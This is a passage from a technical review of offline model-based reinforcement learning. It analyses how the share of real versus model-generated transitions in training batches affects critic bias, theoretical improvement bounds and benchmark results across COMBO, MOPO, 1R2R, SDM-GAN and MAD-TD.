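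| Equally common | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One tenth as common | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

As training moves the policy away from the behaviour policy, new rollouts contain more of the actions the trained policy now prefers. The weight on real data for those actions therefore falls, even though f has not changed.

Combining w with the formula for the best weight shows which f would suit a given pair. If D holds N transitions, the pair has about n = N · d real samples, and the two formulas agree when

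f / (1 − f) = N · d_M · b² / σ².

The logged frequency d cancels out because a pair with more real samples should have more weight on real data, and it already gets more by appearing more often in the real part of the batch. For given N, b and σ, the best f therefore depends only on how often the rollouts visit the pair. With N = 10,000, b = 0.1 and σ = 1, a pair that makes up 0.1% of the rollouts needs f = 0.09, one that makes up 1% needs 0.5, and one that makes up 5% needs 0.83. Model bias and outcome noise also vary between pairs, so a single ratio has to be a compromise.

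If a pair never appears in the log, d is zero and w is zero for every f below 1. If it never appears in the rollouts, w is 1 for every f above 0. In a table-based critic, f therefore has no direct effect on pairs that appear in only one source. It can still affect them indirectly, because the target includes the critic's estimate for the next state, where both sources may have data.

A neural network removes this separation because its parameters are shared between pairs. Take the earlier example with two actions, where the log gives a mean return of 1.0 for action a and the model predicts 1.5 for the unlogged action b. Suppose the critic has a single parameter θ and assigns the value θ to a and 2θ to b. It cannot match both numbers, so it minimises

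f · (θ − 1)² + (1 − f) · (2θ − 1.5)².

| f | Critic's value for a | Critic's value for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.91 |

Raising f moves the critic's estimate for b further above the model's prediction, even though there is no real data for b, because the critic increasingly fits a and extrapolates from it to b. A higher share of real data can therefore make a critic more optimistic about an action that nobody logged. The effect should be weaker in a large network, which has enough parameters to fit both values, but training runs for a limited number of steps and f still determines how many examples of each action the network is trained on.

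### COMBO's safe-improvement bound

The main theorem in *COMBO* extends the trade-off to the return of a whole policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's return is no lower than the behaviour policy's return minus ζ. Leaving out constant factors,

ζ = [γ · f / (1 − γ)²] · S + [γ · (1 − f) / (1 − γ)²] · M − β · C / (1 − γ).

A negative ζ guarantees that the learned policy is better than the behaviour policy.

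S is the sampling error. It averages the following quantity over the states that the learned policy visits in the real environment:

√( |A| · D_CQL / |D(s)| ).

|A| is the number of actions, |D(s)| is the number of logged visits to state s, and D_CQL measures how far the learned policy's action probabilities are from the behaviour policy's. S is large if the policy visits states with few records or picks actions that were unusual there. The full version of the theorem replaces D_CQL with D_CQL + 1, so some sampling error remains even if the two policies are identical.

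M is the model error, measured as the total variation distance between the learned and real next-state distributions. The last term contains the conservatism coefficient β and a positive constant C. The average conservatism penalty must be at least C larger for the learned policy than for the behaviour policy.

If S, M and C stay fixed, ζ is linear in f. It is lowest at f = 0 when the model error is smaller than the sampling error, and at f = 1 when the model error is larger. According to the paper, a suitable f gives the best of both model-free and model-based methods. On this part of the bound, it can at most match the better of the two, since a weighted average of two numbers is never below both. The paper recommends moving f towards 0 when data is scarce and the model is good, and towards 1 when the dynamics are hard to learn.

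The f in the proof also differs from the f in the training loop. The proof assumes that the target at every state-action pair takes a fraction f from logged counts and 1 − f from the model. In a table-based critic, the actual fraction from logged counts is w, which can be very different from f. At an unlogged pair, the critic relies entirely on the model, but the proof counts only 1 − f of the model error. The proof then adds f times a sampling error for data that does not exist, and the paper keeps that error finite by setting the missing count to a small number below 1.

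### Why the guarantee fails at f = 0

The constant C depends on f as well. As before, let ρ be the frequency of a state-action pair in the policy's rollouts. The average conservatism penalty across those rollouts, before multiplying by β, is

ν(f) = average over rollouts of (ρ − d) / (f · d + (1 − f) · ρ).

The interpolation lemma in *COMBO* shows that ν is never negative, grows with f, and equals zero at f = 0. The proof is short. The derivative of ν with respect to f is the average of

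(ρ − d)² / (f · d + (1 − f) · ρ)²,

which cannot be negative. At f = 0 the denominator in ν is just ρ. This cancels the ρ used to take the average and leaves the sum of ρ − d over all pairs. Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the sum is 0. The cancellation requires the rollouts to have some chance of visiting every logged pair, however small.

At f = 0, individual pairs still receive penalties and bonuses, but these cancel on average for both the learned policy's rollouts and the behaviour policy's, so ν is zero for both. The theorem applies only if the learned policy's ν is larger by at least some positive C, which is impossible when both are zero. The proof can still bound how much worse the learned policy might be, but it cannot guarantee an improvement for any β. Choosing f from the two error terms alone would give f = 0 whenever the model is more accurate than the data.

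An example with two state-action pairs shows how this changes the best ratio. The two pairs appear equally often in the log, while 90% of the learned policy's rollouts visit the first pair. The behaviour policy's rollouts match the log, so ν is zero for that policy at every f. Suppose the sampling term reduces the guaranteed return by 60 at f = 1 and the model term reduces it by 20 at f = 0. The results below use γ = 0.99 and hold the policy fixed.

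| f | Sampling and model terms | ν(f) | ζ with β = 0.5 | ζ with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 0.08 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 0.22 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.38 | 21.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 0.53 | 25.7 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.64 | 28.0 | −4.0 |

With β = 0.5, the best ratio in the table is 0.2. With β = 1, it is 1, even though the model is three times as accurate as the data by this measure. So the bound defines a best f only once β is fixed. Other frequencies would give different curves, and for some of them the best ratio would stay at an end of its range for any β.

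The table overstates the benefit of a large β, because the learned policy changes with β. Training maximises the return in the blend of log and model, minus β · ν/(1 − γ). A larger β therefore favours policies with a smaller ν, which also reduces C. The paper suggests increasing β until ζ is negative, but an inequality in its proof shows that β · C/(1 − γ) can't exceed the learned policy's advantage over the behaviour policy in the blend. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, that advantage is at most 2/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99.

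The full theorem multiplies the error terms by 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 39,600 at the same discount factor. It therefore guarantees an improvement only if the weighted average of sampling and model error is below about 0.005. In the table, the model term of 20 corresponds to a total variation distance of only 0.0005. Few learned models of robots or patients are likely to be that accurate, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the terms interact than for guaranteeing that a policy will improve. *COMBO* leaves a method for choosing f from the model error to future work.

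### A bound that favours a rising ratio

Lai and colleagues analyse a simpler algorithm called fitted value iteration, which estimates the value V(s) of each state. In each of K rounds, the algorithm samples N states from a fixed distribution. For every action in each state, it obtains the next state s′ from the real environment with probability f and from the model otherwise. The new target for a state is the highest value of r + γ · V(s′) over its actions. The algorithm then fits a new value function to these targets. The expected number of real samples per round is N_real = N · |A| · f.

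The theorem bounds the gap between the optimal return and the return of the resulting policy. Two of its four terms don't involve the ratio. One comes from the limits of the chosen type of value function and the other from stopping after K rounds. The other two terms are proportional to

( (f · |A| / N_real) · [log(N_real / (f · |A|)) + log(K/δ)] )^(1/(2p))

and

σ_m · Φ⁻¹( 1 − f · δ / (8 · K · N_real · (1 − f)) ).

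The first of these is the error from fitting the value function to a limited number of states. The exponent p sets how the theorem averages errors across states. The second is the model error. σ_m is the typical size of the model's next-state errors, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

For a given number of real samples, a lower f means more synthetic samples and so more states in total, which reduces the fitting error but increases the chance of a large model error. In both terms f appears mainly as f/N_real, and Lai and colleagues conclude that f/N_real has a best value. If f = 0.05 is best with 10,000 real samples, then f = 0.5 would be about right with 100,000. In online training N_real keeps growing, so f should rise too, and they used this idea to design a controller that learns a schedule for f.

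The theorem covers deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and it assumes that the reward function is known. Real transitions therefore contain no error, and the bound has no term corresponding to the σ²/n of the single-mean example. If the total number of samples N were fixed, raising f would only reduce the model error, and f = 1 would always be best. The trade-off exists because real data is scarce and synthetic samples allow the algorithm to fit more states. In a hospital, where patients in the same recorded state respond differently to the same drug, noise would be a further reason to keep f low when data is scarce.

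The theorem also assumes that the sizes of the model's errors follow a half-normal distribution, so small errors are the most common and their frequency falls rapidly with size. Lai and colleagues checked this by testing MBPO's model on newly collected data, typically 10,000 transitions, and found a distribution close to half-normal. This is reasonable evidence for the assumption in online training. Offline, the largest errors probably occur at actions missing from the log, and a single σ_m for all states and actions would not show them.

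The formula can't give a specific ratio, because whether a higher f helps depends on constant factors that it leaves out. The model term changes little with f. With δ = 0.1, 100 rounds and 10,000 real samples, the factor that multiplies σ_m is 6.1 at f = 0.05, 5.6 at f = 0.5 and 5.3 at f = 0.8. This is because the proof has to allow for the worst error among all the synthetic samples, and removing most of them lowers that worst case only slightly. Over the same range, the fitting term increases about fourfold if p = 1, ignoring the logarithms.

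### Applying the argument to a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, N_real does not grow, so the theorem does not support raising f during training. It does suggest a higher f for a larger dataset if the model's accuracy stays the same, but a larger dataset also produces a better model.

The single-mean formula shows how much this matters. Timor and colleagues, who study how to split a data budget between learning dynamics and learning rewards, assume that model error falls as a power of the number of samples. Suppose the bias in the example is 0.1 at n = 25 and falls in proportion to n^(−a) as n grows to 400.

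| Exponent a | Model bias at n = 400 | Best f at n = 25 | Best f at n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The standard error of the real average is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of real data. If the model's error falls at the same rate as data is added, the best ratio stays the same, and if it falls faster, the best ratio falls. More data is a reason for a higher f only if the model's error falls more slowly. This could happen if the network is too simple to represent the dynamics, because extra data cannot remove the resulting error.

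Coverage is another problem. The algorithm that Lai and colleagues analyse can obtain a real outcome for any action in any sampled state, which a fixed log can't provide. It also draws states from the same distribution whatever the ratio, while in offline training a higher f replaces rollout states with logged ones. At f = 0.95, only 5% of each batch can train the critic on states and actions outside the log.

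The theorem handles coverage through a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often some sequence of policies could visit a state than the sampling distribution does. The coefficient has to be finite, so the sampling distribution must include every state those policies could reach. But the coefficient does not change with f, and no other term in the bound grows when a higher f removes useful rollouts from the batch. The argument for raising f therefore includes the gain in accuracy but not the possible loss of coverage.

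### Choosing a ratio when the model's bias is uncertain

Under all the bounds, a less accurate model is a reason to raise f and scarcer data is a reason to lower it, other things being equal. A practitioner can estimate reward noise from repeated visits to similar states and measure the model's accuracy on held-out transitions. Neither measurement covers actions missing from the log.

The numerical values are much less useful, because bounds of this kind are usually far too loose, as was the one Timor and colleagues tested. A loose bound can still have its minimum in the right place, as it did in the review experiments. But those experiments used fixed labels, while a critic's targets change as it learns.

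The single-mean formula can be used to calculate roughly how much a wrong guess would increase the error. Suppose n = 100 and σ = 1, and the practitioner knows only that the model's bias is between 0.05 and 0.2. The best f is 0.2 if the bias is 0.05 and 0.8 if the bias is 0.2. Choosing 0.2 when 0.8 is best, or the reverse, makes the expected squared error 3.25 times its minimum. Choosing 0.5 makes it 1.56 times the minimum in both cases.

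An even split is therefore a reasonable starting point when nobody knows which source is more accurate, as long as the important state-action pairs appear in both. If an action has no logged examples, only the uncertainty penalty or the conservatism term can protect against a bad prediction.

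## How much performance changes with the ratio

Experiments that change only f within an algorithm give results that seem to conflict. In one, removing the last 5% of real data made no clear difference. In another, going from half real data to none reduced the average score by more than half. In a third, a critic trained only on real data overestimated values badly, and replacing 5% of that data with model predictions largely fixed the problem. The experiments used different algorithms and tasks and covered different parts of the range from f = 0 to f = 1.

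### From 5% real data to none

While developing MOPO, Yu and colleagues compared training on batches with no real data (f = 0) and with 5% real data (f = 0.05). For simplicity, they used MBPO, which has no uncertainty penalty. They ran it on 12 D4RL datasets covering three simulated robots (halfcheetah, hopper and Walker2d) and four types of data. MBPO scored higher without real data on 6 of the 12 datasets. On 9 of the 12, its score at f = 0 was within one standard deviation of its score at f = 0.05. They concluded that the two settings do not differ significantly.

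One standard deviation is a loose criterion because MBPO's results vary a lot between seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices, such as the starting weights). In the paper's main results, which use f = 0.05 and six seeds, MBPO's average score over the 12 datasets is 23.5 and its average standard deviation is 12.9. On the medium-replay data for hopper, it scored 49.8 with a standard deviation of 30.4, so a version without real data could have scored 20 or 80 and still counted as a match.

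The paper does not give the number of seeds for this comparison. If f made no difference, about 9 of the 12 scores would fall within one standard deviation by chance with three seeds per setting, and about 11 with six. The result is therefore roughly what we would expect if f had no effect, but it is also compatible with large effects on single datasets. The average difference over all 12 datasets would have been more informative than the counts. With six seeds, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, small enough to detect a change of about 6 points.

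MBPO also did badly at f = 0.05, scoring below 10 on 5 of the 12 datasets (a random policy scores 0). Removing real data couldn't do much more harm on those five, because the policy was already failing.

Another comparison in the same paper shows how large the noise can be. MBPO and MOPO without its penalty should be nearly the same algorithm, but on the jumping task MBPO's return averaged 2,971 over three seeds, while MOPO without its penalty averaged −981 over six, with a standard deviation of 5,625. The effect of changing the ratio would have to be very large to be distinguishable from this noise.

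### From half real data to none

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, compared f = 0.5 with f = 0 and found a much clearer difference. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains policies that avoid bad outcomes. At each step of a rollout, it samples ten possible next states from the model and picks from the lowest-valued 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on a parameter. This makes the rollouts pessimistic, so 1R2R does not need a separate uncertainty penalty.

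The test used the Walker2d robot with a random horizontal force pushing on it. The force drifted over time, up to 7 newtons in the moderate version and 12 in the high one. Each version had three types of dataset, and each setting had five seeds. The table gives scores on the D4RL scale, with standard deviations over seeds. The last two columns average only the worst 10% of test episodes, the measure that 1R2R was tuned to improve on these tasks.

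| Dataset | Force | Average return, f = 0.5 | Average return, f = 0 | Worst 10%, f = 0.5 | Worst 10%, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Moderate | 67.3 ± 7.8 | 34.0 ± 13.3 | 29.9 ± 8.7 | 15.0 ± 7.7 |
| Medium | High | 59.5 ± 11.8 | 28.0 ± 4.9 | 19.4 ± 12.6 | 0.6 ± 0.7 |
| Medium-replay | Moderate | 53.9 ± 9.4 | 30.9 ± 19.7 | 30.1 ± 7.2 | 10.8 ± 14.4 |
| Medium-replay | High | 84.1 ± 5.3 | 26.4 ± 10.8 | 46.0 ± 10.1 | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
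| Medium-expert | Moderate | 72.2 ± 7.3 | 22.9 ± 9.6 | 34.8 ± 6.5 | 7.7 ± 5.6 |
| Medium-expert | High | 49.9 ± 15.4 | 21.3 ± 11.2 | 10.8 ± 4.3 | 7.3 ± 5.4 |
| Mean | | 64.5 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 7.2 |

The average return fell on all six datasets, by 58% overall. Seed noise is unlikely to explain this, since the smallest drop, on medium-replay data with the moderate force, is 2.4 times its standard error, and the other five are more than 3 times theirs. The worst-10% scores fell by 75%, although the drop on the last dataset is too small to be sure of.

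Removing the real data lowered the return about ten times as much as either of two other changes that Rigter and colleagues tested in the same experiment. Using 15 models instead of 5 lowered the mean return from 64.5 to 60.1, and sampling 50 candidate next states instead of 10 lowered it to 61.7.

The main weakness is that all six datasets come from one robot, which makes them closer to variations on one test than to six separate tests. The result may not carry over to other robots or to tasks without random forces. The paper says that f = 0.5 also worked better than fully synthetic batches during tuning, but gives no scores for that comparison.

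### The whole range in one algorithm

*Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests f at 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Its algorithm, SDM-GAN, keeps the policy close to the logged data with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish logged state-action pairs from pairs that the policy would produce. Training pushes the policy towards actions that the discriminator cannot distinguish from logged ones.

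The sweep used 16 D4RL datasets: nine for the three robots above, three for mazes and four for a robot hand. All other settings stayed at the values used for f = 0.5, where the average score was 75.2. The main findings were:

- f = 0.5 gave a higher mean score than f = 0.8 on 11 of the 16 datasets.
- f = 1 generally did worse than both 0.5 and 0.8.
- f = 0 and f = 0.05 generally scored lower than f = 0.5, and their results varied more between runs relative to their scores.

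The evidence that a ratio of 0.5 works better than 0.8 is weak. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur by chance about one time in five. *COMBO* also compares these two values. The evidence that very low and very high ratios do worse than intermediate ones is more convincing because it covers several settings and a wide range of tasks.

Counts are also safer than averages for these datasets because scores on the three mazes are so high that they make up 30% of the total at f = 0.5. A change in one maze can therefore outweigh changes on several robots.

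Neither end of this sweep removes logged data or model predictions from training entirely. At f = 0 the critic and the policy train on rollouts alone, but the discriminator still uses logged state-action pairs and pulls the policy towards them. At f = 1 the discriminator's examples of the policy's behaviour still include next states predicted by the model. An algorithm without a discriminator could have a larger drop in performance at either end.

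### A small synthetic share in online training

*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) starts from the other end of the range. It studies online training with many network updates per new real step, a setup that often makes the critic unstable.

The suspected cause was the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy prefers but the stored data does not contain. To check this, Voelcker and colleagues trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5% of its transitions. They then reset the simulator to those states, took the current policy's action in each one and recorded the resulting transition. The critic's error was larger on these new transitions than on the set-aside ones from the same states. Its overestimation also grew with the number of updates per step.

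MAD-TD replaces a small part of each batch with one-step model predictions. It takes a real state from the batch, lets the current policy choose an action and asks the model for the reward and next state. The default synthetic share is 5%, which is f = 0.95 and comes to about 26 transitions in a batch of 512. (The paper's list of settings gives a "model data proportion" of 0.95, but according to the text this must be the real share.)

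This small share had a large effect on the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control suite, whose simulated bodies include the dog and a humanoid. Without synthetic data, returns on the dog tasks stagnated or fell as the number of updates per step increased, but with 5% synthetic data they rose or stayed level. The gap in the critic's error also closed, and the early overestimation disappeared. The main results use ten seeds per task, twice as many as the 1R2R experiment.

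Voelcker and colleagues then tested larger synthetic shares, at eight updates per real step. Most of the benefit came from the first small amount of synthetic data. Shares well above 5% gave no statistically significant improvement, apart from limited gains in some humanoid runs, and large shares made performance worse. They interpret this decline as a sign that the agent had learned to exploit the model's errors.

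Two details limit the comparison with offline work. The agent keeps collecting real data, which helps correct its mistakes. The version with f = 1 is also not fully model-free, because it still trains the dynamics model and shares its encoder, the part of the network that turns raw states into features. Comparisons with this version therefore measure the effect of synthetic transitions in the batch and exclude any benefit from learning the model itself.

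### Adding rollouts to a small dataset

*In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared real data alone with a mixture on three datasets in its 100-episode experiments, but did not sweep f. The filtered rollouts added about as many synthetic transitions as there were real ones, so f was around 0.5 if batches were sampled uniformly from the combined pool. The table gives scores averaged over five seeds.

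| Training data | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real episodes only | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| Plus 1-step rollouts | 74.5 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Plus 5-step rollouts | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| Plus 10-step rollouts | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Plus filtered rollouts | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |
| 1,000 real episodes only | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

Every kind of rollout helped, but the gain ranged from about 7 points with one-step rollouts to about 23 with filtered ones. The best share of synthetic data probably depends on which kind of rollout is available. Results also varied more with ten-step rollouts, which had standard deviations between 8.7 and 10.3 points, compared with 3.1 or less for five-step rollouts.

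### The results side by side

The next table lists each experiment's values of f and main result. Scores cannot be compared across rows because the algorithms and datasets differ.

| Algorithm | Training data | Values of f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO, no penalty | 12 D4RL datasets | 0, 0.05 | No clear difference; f = 0 higher on 6 of 12 |
| 1R2R | 6 Walker2d datasets with random forces | 0, 0.5 | Mean score 27.3 at f = 0 and 64.5 at f = 0.5 |
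| SDM-GAN | 16 D4RL datasets | 0, 0.05, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 higher than 0.8 on 11 of 16; both ends generally worse than 0.5 |
| MAD-TD | Online, dog and humanoid tasks | 1, 0.95 and lower | Most of the gain by 0.95; worse when most data is synthetic |
| Filtered rollouts | 3 D4RL datasets, 100 episodes each | 1, about 0.5 | Mean score 62.4 at f = 1 and 85.1 with rollouts |

### Why the results differ

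Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different ranges the experiments covered. MBPO showed no clear change in performance between f = 0 and f = 0.05, while 1R2R performed much worse at f = 0 than at f = 0.5. Both results fit a curve that is fairly flat near zero and rises somewhere between 0.05 and 0.5. The SDM-GAN sweep supports this because, within a single algorithm, scores were lower at both 0 and 0.05 than at 0.5. Running MBPO without a penalty at f = 0.5 and 1R2R at f = 0.05 would test this explanation directly, but neither paper reports those runs.

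In MAD-TD, 5% of synthetic data (going from f = 1 to f = 0.95) probably matters so much because it gives the critic its first evidence about actions that only the current policy takes. In MBPO, 5% of real data (going from f = 0 to f = 0.05) made no clear difference, probably because it adds true outcomes for logged actions. The model should already be most accurate on those actions, since it trained on them.

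Voelcker and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation. They kept the synthetic share at 5% but chose the actions at random, and performance dropped to about the level without synthetic data. They also ran SynthER, an earlier method that fills the batch with samples from a generative model of the stored data. It failed on most of the hard tasks, and its critic's values diverged on the tasks it could not learn. Extra data helped little unless it contained the current policy's actions. The second half of the explanation, about real data near f = 0, is still conjecture.

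#### Random environments and the type of model

Rigter and colleagues suggest that real data helped because their model was inaccurate. Its Gaussian predictions may poorly describe a robot under random forces. They did not test this explanation with another type of model.

In the single-mean formula, noisier outcomes alone favor a lower f. So if the random forces explain the loss at f = 0, they must have done so by making the model worse.

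Two results also give reason to doubt that randomness is the main cause. SDM-GAN did worse at f = 0 than at f = 0.5 on the D4RL robots, which have no random forces. In the 1R2R results, the mean loss was 35 points with the moderate force and 39 with the high one, a small difference given the noise. Running 1R2R at f = 0 on the ordinary Walker2d datasets would help settle the question.

Errors building up over long rollouts can't explain the 1R2R result, because 1R2R used single-step rollouts on all six datasets. MBPO used five-step rollouts on 10 of its 12 datasets and showed no clear loss at f = 0.

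The quality of the model affects how useful synthetic data is. When Voelcker and colleagues shrank MAD-TD's dynamics model, performance fell steadily. A model with 64 units per hidden layer, down from 512, still helped, but training with smaller models did worse than training without synthetic data. They tested only one synthetic share, so the results don't show how far the best f would move as the model gets worse.

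#### Pessimism that changes with the ratio

Changing f also changes how cautious the critic is in MOPO, as it does in COMBO. MOPO penalizes only synthetic rewards, so for a state-action pair that is equally common in both buffers, raising f from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the average penalty from 95% of its full size to 50%. Yu and colleagues avoided this complication by running their comparison without the penalty, so their result may not hold for MOPO itself.

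The same problem affects 1R2R, where only the rollouts contain pessimistic next states. At f = 0.5 half of each batch is pessimistic, and at f = 0 all of it is. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from too much caution rather than model error.

Two results make it less likely that excess caution explains the whole loss. The largest loss, 57.7 points, came on a dataset with the mildest setting, where 1R2R picks from the worst 90% of candidate states. Excess caution should also hurt the worst episodes less than the average one, but the worst 10% lost proportionally more. Six datasets are too few to rule out excess caution as the full explanation, and a proper test would adjust the pessimism at f = 0 to match the average level at f = 0.5.

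#### Size and breadth of the data

The theory suggests that the best f depends on the amount of data, but none of these sweeps varied dataset size and the ratio together. The experiments with 100 episodes show large gains from rollouts when data is scarce. They do not include rollouts with all 1,000 episodes, so it is unclear how much smaller the gain would be with more data. They show only that there was less room for improvement with all 1,000, since scores with real data alone were already around 90.

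There is slightly more evidence on whether the breadth of the logged data matters. In the 1R2R experiment, removing real data reduced performance by an average of 32 points on medium datasets, 40 on medium-replay and 39 on medium-expert. Medium-replay data is the most diverse of the three, so there is no sign that diverse data reduced the need for real transitions. But there were only two datasets of each type, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

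#### Settings tuned for one ratio

Holding everything else fixed makes a sweep easy to interpret, but it favours the ratio for which the other settings were chosen. Rigter and colleagues tuned the rollout length and the level of risk aversion for each dataset at f = 0.5, by testing policies in the real environment, and then used the same settings for the runs at f = 0. Tuning these settings for f = 0 might have narrowed the 37-point gap, although it would be hard to close completely.

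Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, ran MOPO with different numbers of models and rollout lengths on medium-replay data for halfcheetah and hopper. Performance fell sharply with a single model, and the best combination differed between the two robots. Their own method, MORAL, removes the need to choose a rollout length by extending its synthetic data one step at a time and choosing a pessimistic next state from ten candidates. Its batches still combine real and synthetic transitions, so the ratio must still be chosen.

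A fairer sweep would tune the other settings separately at each value of f. For 1R2R, testing two rollout lengths and three levels of risk aversion at five values of f, with five seeds each, would take 150 runs per dataset. Each run took Rigter and colleagues 16 to 24 hours on one older GPU, so a single dataset would need at least 2,400 GPU-hours. With newer code, Jackson and colleagues measured 14 minutes for a MOPO run, and at that speed 150 runs would take about 35 hours.

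## Choosing a fixed ratio without testing in the real environment

The sweeps above scored each ratio by running the trained policies in a simulator. Someone who has only a log would have to run them in the real environment, which offline training is meant to avoid. Testing five ratios, with three seeds each and ten episodes per policy, takes 150 real episodes. If each episode is one patient's treatment, policies trained at the worst ratio would treat 30 patients. So the ratio has to come from an earlier paper or from a score computed from the log alone.

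### The ratios that published methods use

| Method | Real-data ratio f | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO (2019, online) | 0.05, according to later papers | Unexplained |
| MOPO (2020) | 0.05 | Inherited from MBPO, compared only with 0 |
| COMBO (2021) | 0.5, but 0.8 on two Walker2d datasets | Tuned with an offline rule |
| 1R2R (2022) | 0.5 | Tuned; worked better than 0 |
| SDM-GAN (2022) | 0.5 | Default, supported by a sweep of five values |
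| MAD-TD (2024, online) | 0.95 | Default, supported by tests of lower values |
| ORPO (2024), rollout policy | 0.05 | Inherited from MOPO |
| ORPO (2024), final policy | 0.5 on medium-replay data, 0.05 on other D4RL data | Unexplained |
| Filtered rollouts (2026) | About 0.5 if sampling is uniform | Side effect of the buffer sizes |

According to later papers, not Janner and colleagues' own, the 5% setting started in online training with MBPO. MOPO carried it over to fixed datasets. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) then used it in their algorithm ORPO, described in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, and gave MOPO as the reason. The papers on these three methods report no search that singled out 5%.

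A low ratio makes sense early in online training because the real buffer holds only a few thousand transitions, and a high ratio would repeat each of them very often. New real data also keeps correcting the model. Neither reason applies to a fixed dataset of a million transitions, so the history of the 5% figure is weak evidence for using it offline.

ORPO trains two policies. The first earns a bonus for reaching states where the model is uncertain, so its rollouts go further from the logged data. The second, which is the one to be deployed, learns from logged data and both policies' rollouts, with an uncertainty penalty on the synthetic rewards. For the second policy, Zhai and colleagues use ten times as much real data on medium-replay datasets as on the rest of D4RL. COMBO instead makes its exceptions for two narrow datasets, where it uses extra real data. On Walker2d's medium dataset,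 COMBO uses f = 0.8 and ORPO uses f = 0.05. The algorithms differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which ratio is better, but a newcomer who copies a default could end up with either.

Researchers also copy defaults as a set. MoBRAC, which Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes all its settings for training and sampling the dynamics model from MOPO.

### Tuning that papers leave out

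A published default may also depend on the unreported trial runs that Jackson and colleagues found behind many offline results. The amount of tuning differs between papers, so the scores partly reflect each team's resources. In model-based papers, the code often also includes the target environment's rule for when an episode ends, information that a practitioner with only a log may not have.

To measure the effect of tuning, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per method, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then simulated tuning 500 times on each of nine datasets. Each simulation tried eight of the policies one episode at a time, using a standard algorithm to choose the next one. After each episode, it recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far.

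On every dataset outside simulated locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower among ten methods, however many trial episodes they had. They also failed to beat behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions. These methods were developed mainly on running and hopping robots. Their default ratios come from the same few tasks, so there is little reason to expect those ratios to suit a different kind of problem.

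A handful of real trials would not reliably fix a bad choice either. Among policies trained on hopper-medium with ReBRAC, a model-free method, one group had mediocre average returns, but its best episodes had higher returns than the best episodes of policies with better averages. Over the first few trials, the chance of preferring one of the mediocre policies rose with the number of episodes.

### COMBO's rule

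Although it leaves open how to set f from the model's error, *COMBO* proposes a way to choose f with no real trials. It works as follows:

1. Train one policy and critic with f = 0.5 and another with f = 0.8.
2. For each run, compute the conservatism term without its coefficient β. This is the critic's average value on state-action pairs from rollouts minus its average value on logged pairs.
3. Keep the run with the lower result.

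The reasoning is that a critic that overestimates unlogged actions will give rollout pairs higher values than logged pairs, so a low term suggests that the critic is not overestimating them. The paper shows the outcome for two datasets.

| Dataset | Score, f = 0.5 | Term, f = 0.5 | Score, f = 0.8 | Term, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 97.2 | −2,035.9 | 93.8 | −21.3 |
| walker2d-medium | 70.9 | −1,707.0 | 81.9 | −1,991.2 |

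The rule picked the better run both times, but random choice would do the same one time in four. The hopper difference of 3.4 points is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the winning score is ±2.2, and if the other score has the same interval, the interval for the difference is about ±3.1.

There is better evidence for using the same rule to choose β. The paper compares β = 0.5 with β = 5 on nine datasets, and the run with the lower term scored higher every time. The margin was only 0.6 points on one dataset but at least 13 on the other eight. Setting β = 5 gave the lower term on only four of the nine, so the rule was not just favouring the stronger penalty. The scores for the two values differed by 42 points on average, which made this an easier test than choosing between ratios of 0.5 and 0.8.

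The size of the term is hard to interpret. An expert hopper policy earns about 3,234 over 1,000 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the value of a good state should be around 320. The gap between the two average values was 2,036, which is far larger. Even if the recorded number includes the factor β = 5, the gap would be about 407. The critic in the winning run was therefore badly wrong in absolute terms, and only the order of the two terms was useful. The difference between the terms also did not track the difference in scores. It was about 2,015 on hopper, where the ratio hardly mattered, and 284 on Walker2d, where it mattered more.

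Choosing f this way has a problem that choosing β does not, because f changes the mixed batch on which the critic fits its targets. For a critic stored as a table, one round of training changes the term by

−β · sum over pairs of (ρ − d)² / (f · d + (1 − f) · ρ),

where ρ and d are again a pair's frequencies in the rollouts and the log. Suppose there are two pairs, the log contains them equally often, and 90% of rollout steps visit the first. The change is −0.76β at f = 0.5 and −0.66β at f = 0.8, which favours 0.5. If the log is the lopsided source and the rollouts are even, the changes are −0.76β and −1.08β, which favours 0.8. In both cases the preference comes from the arithmetic and would be there even if the two policies were equally good.

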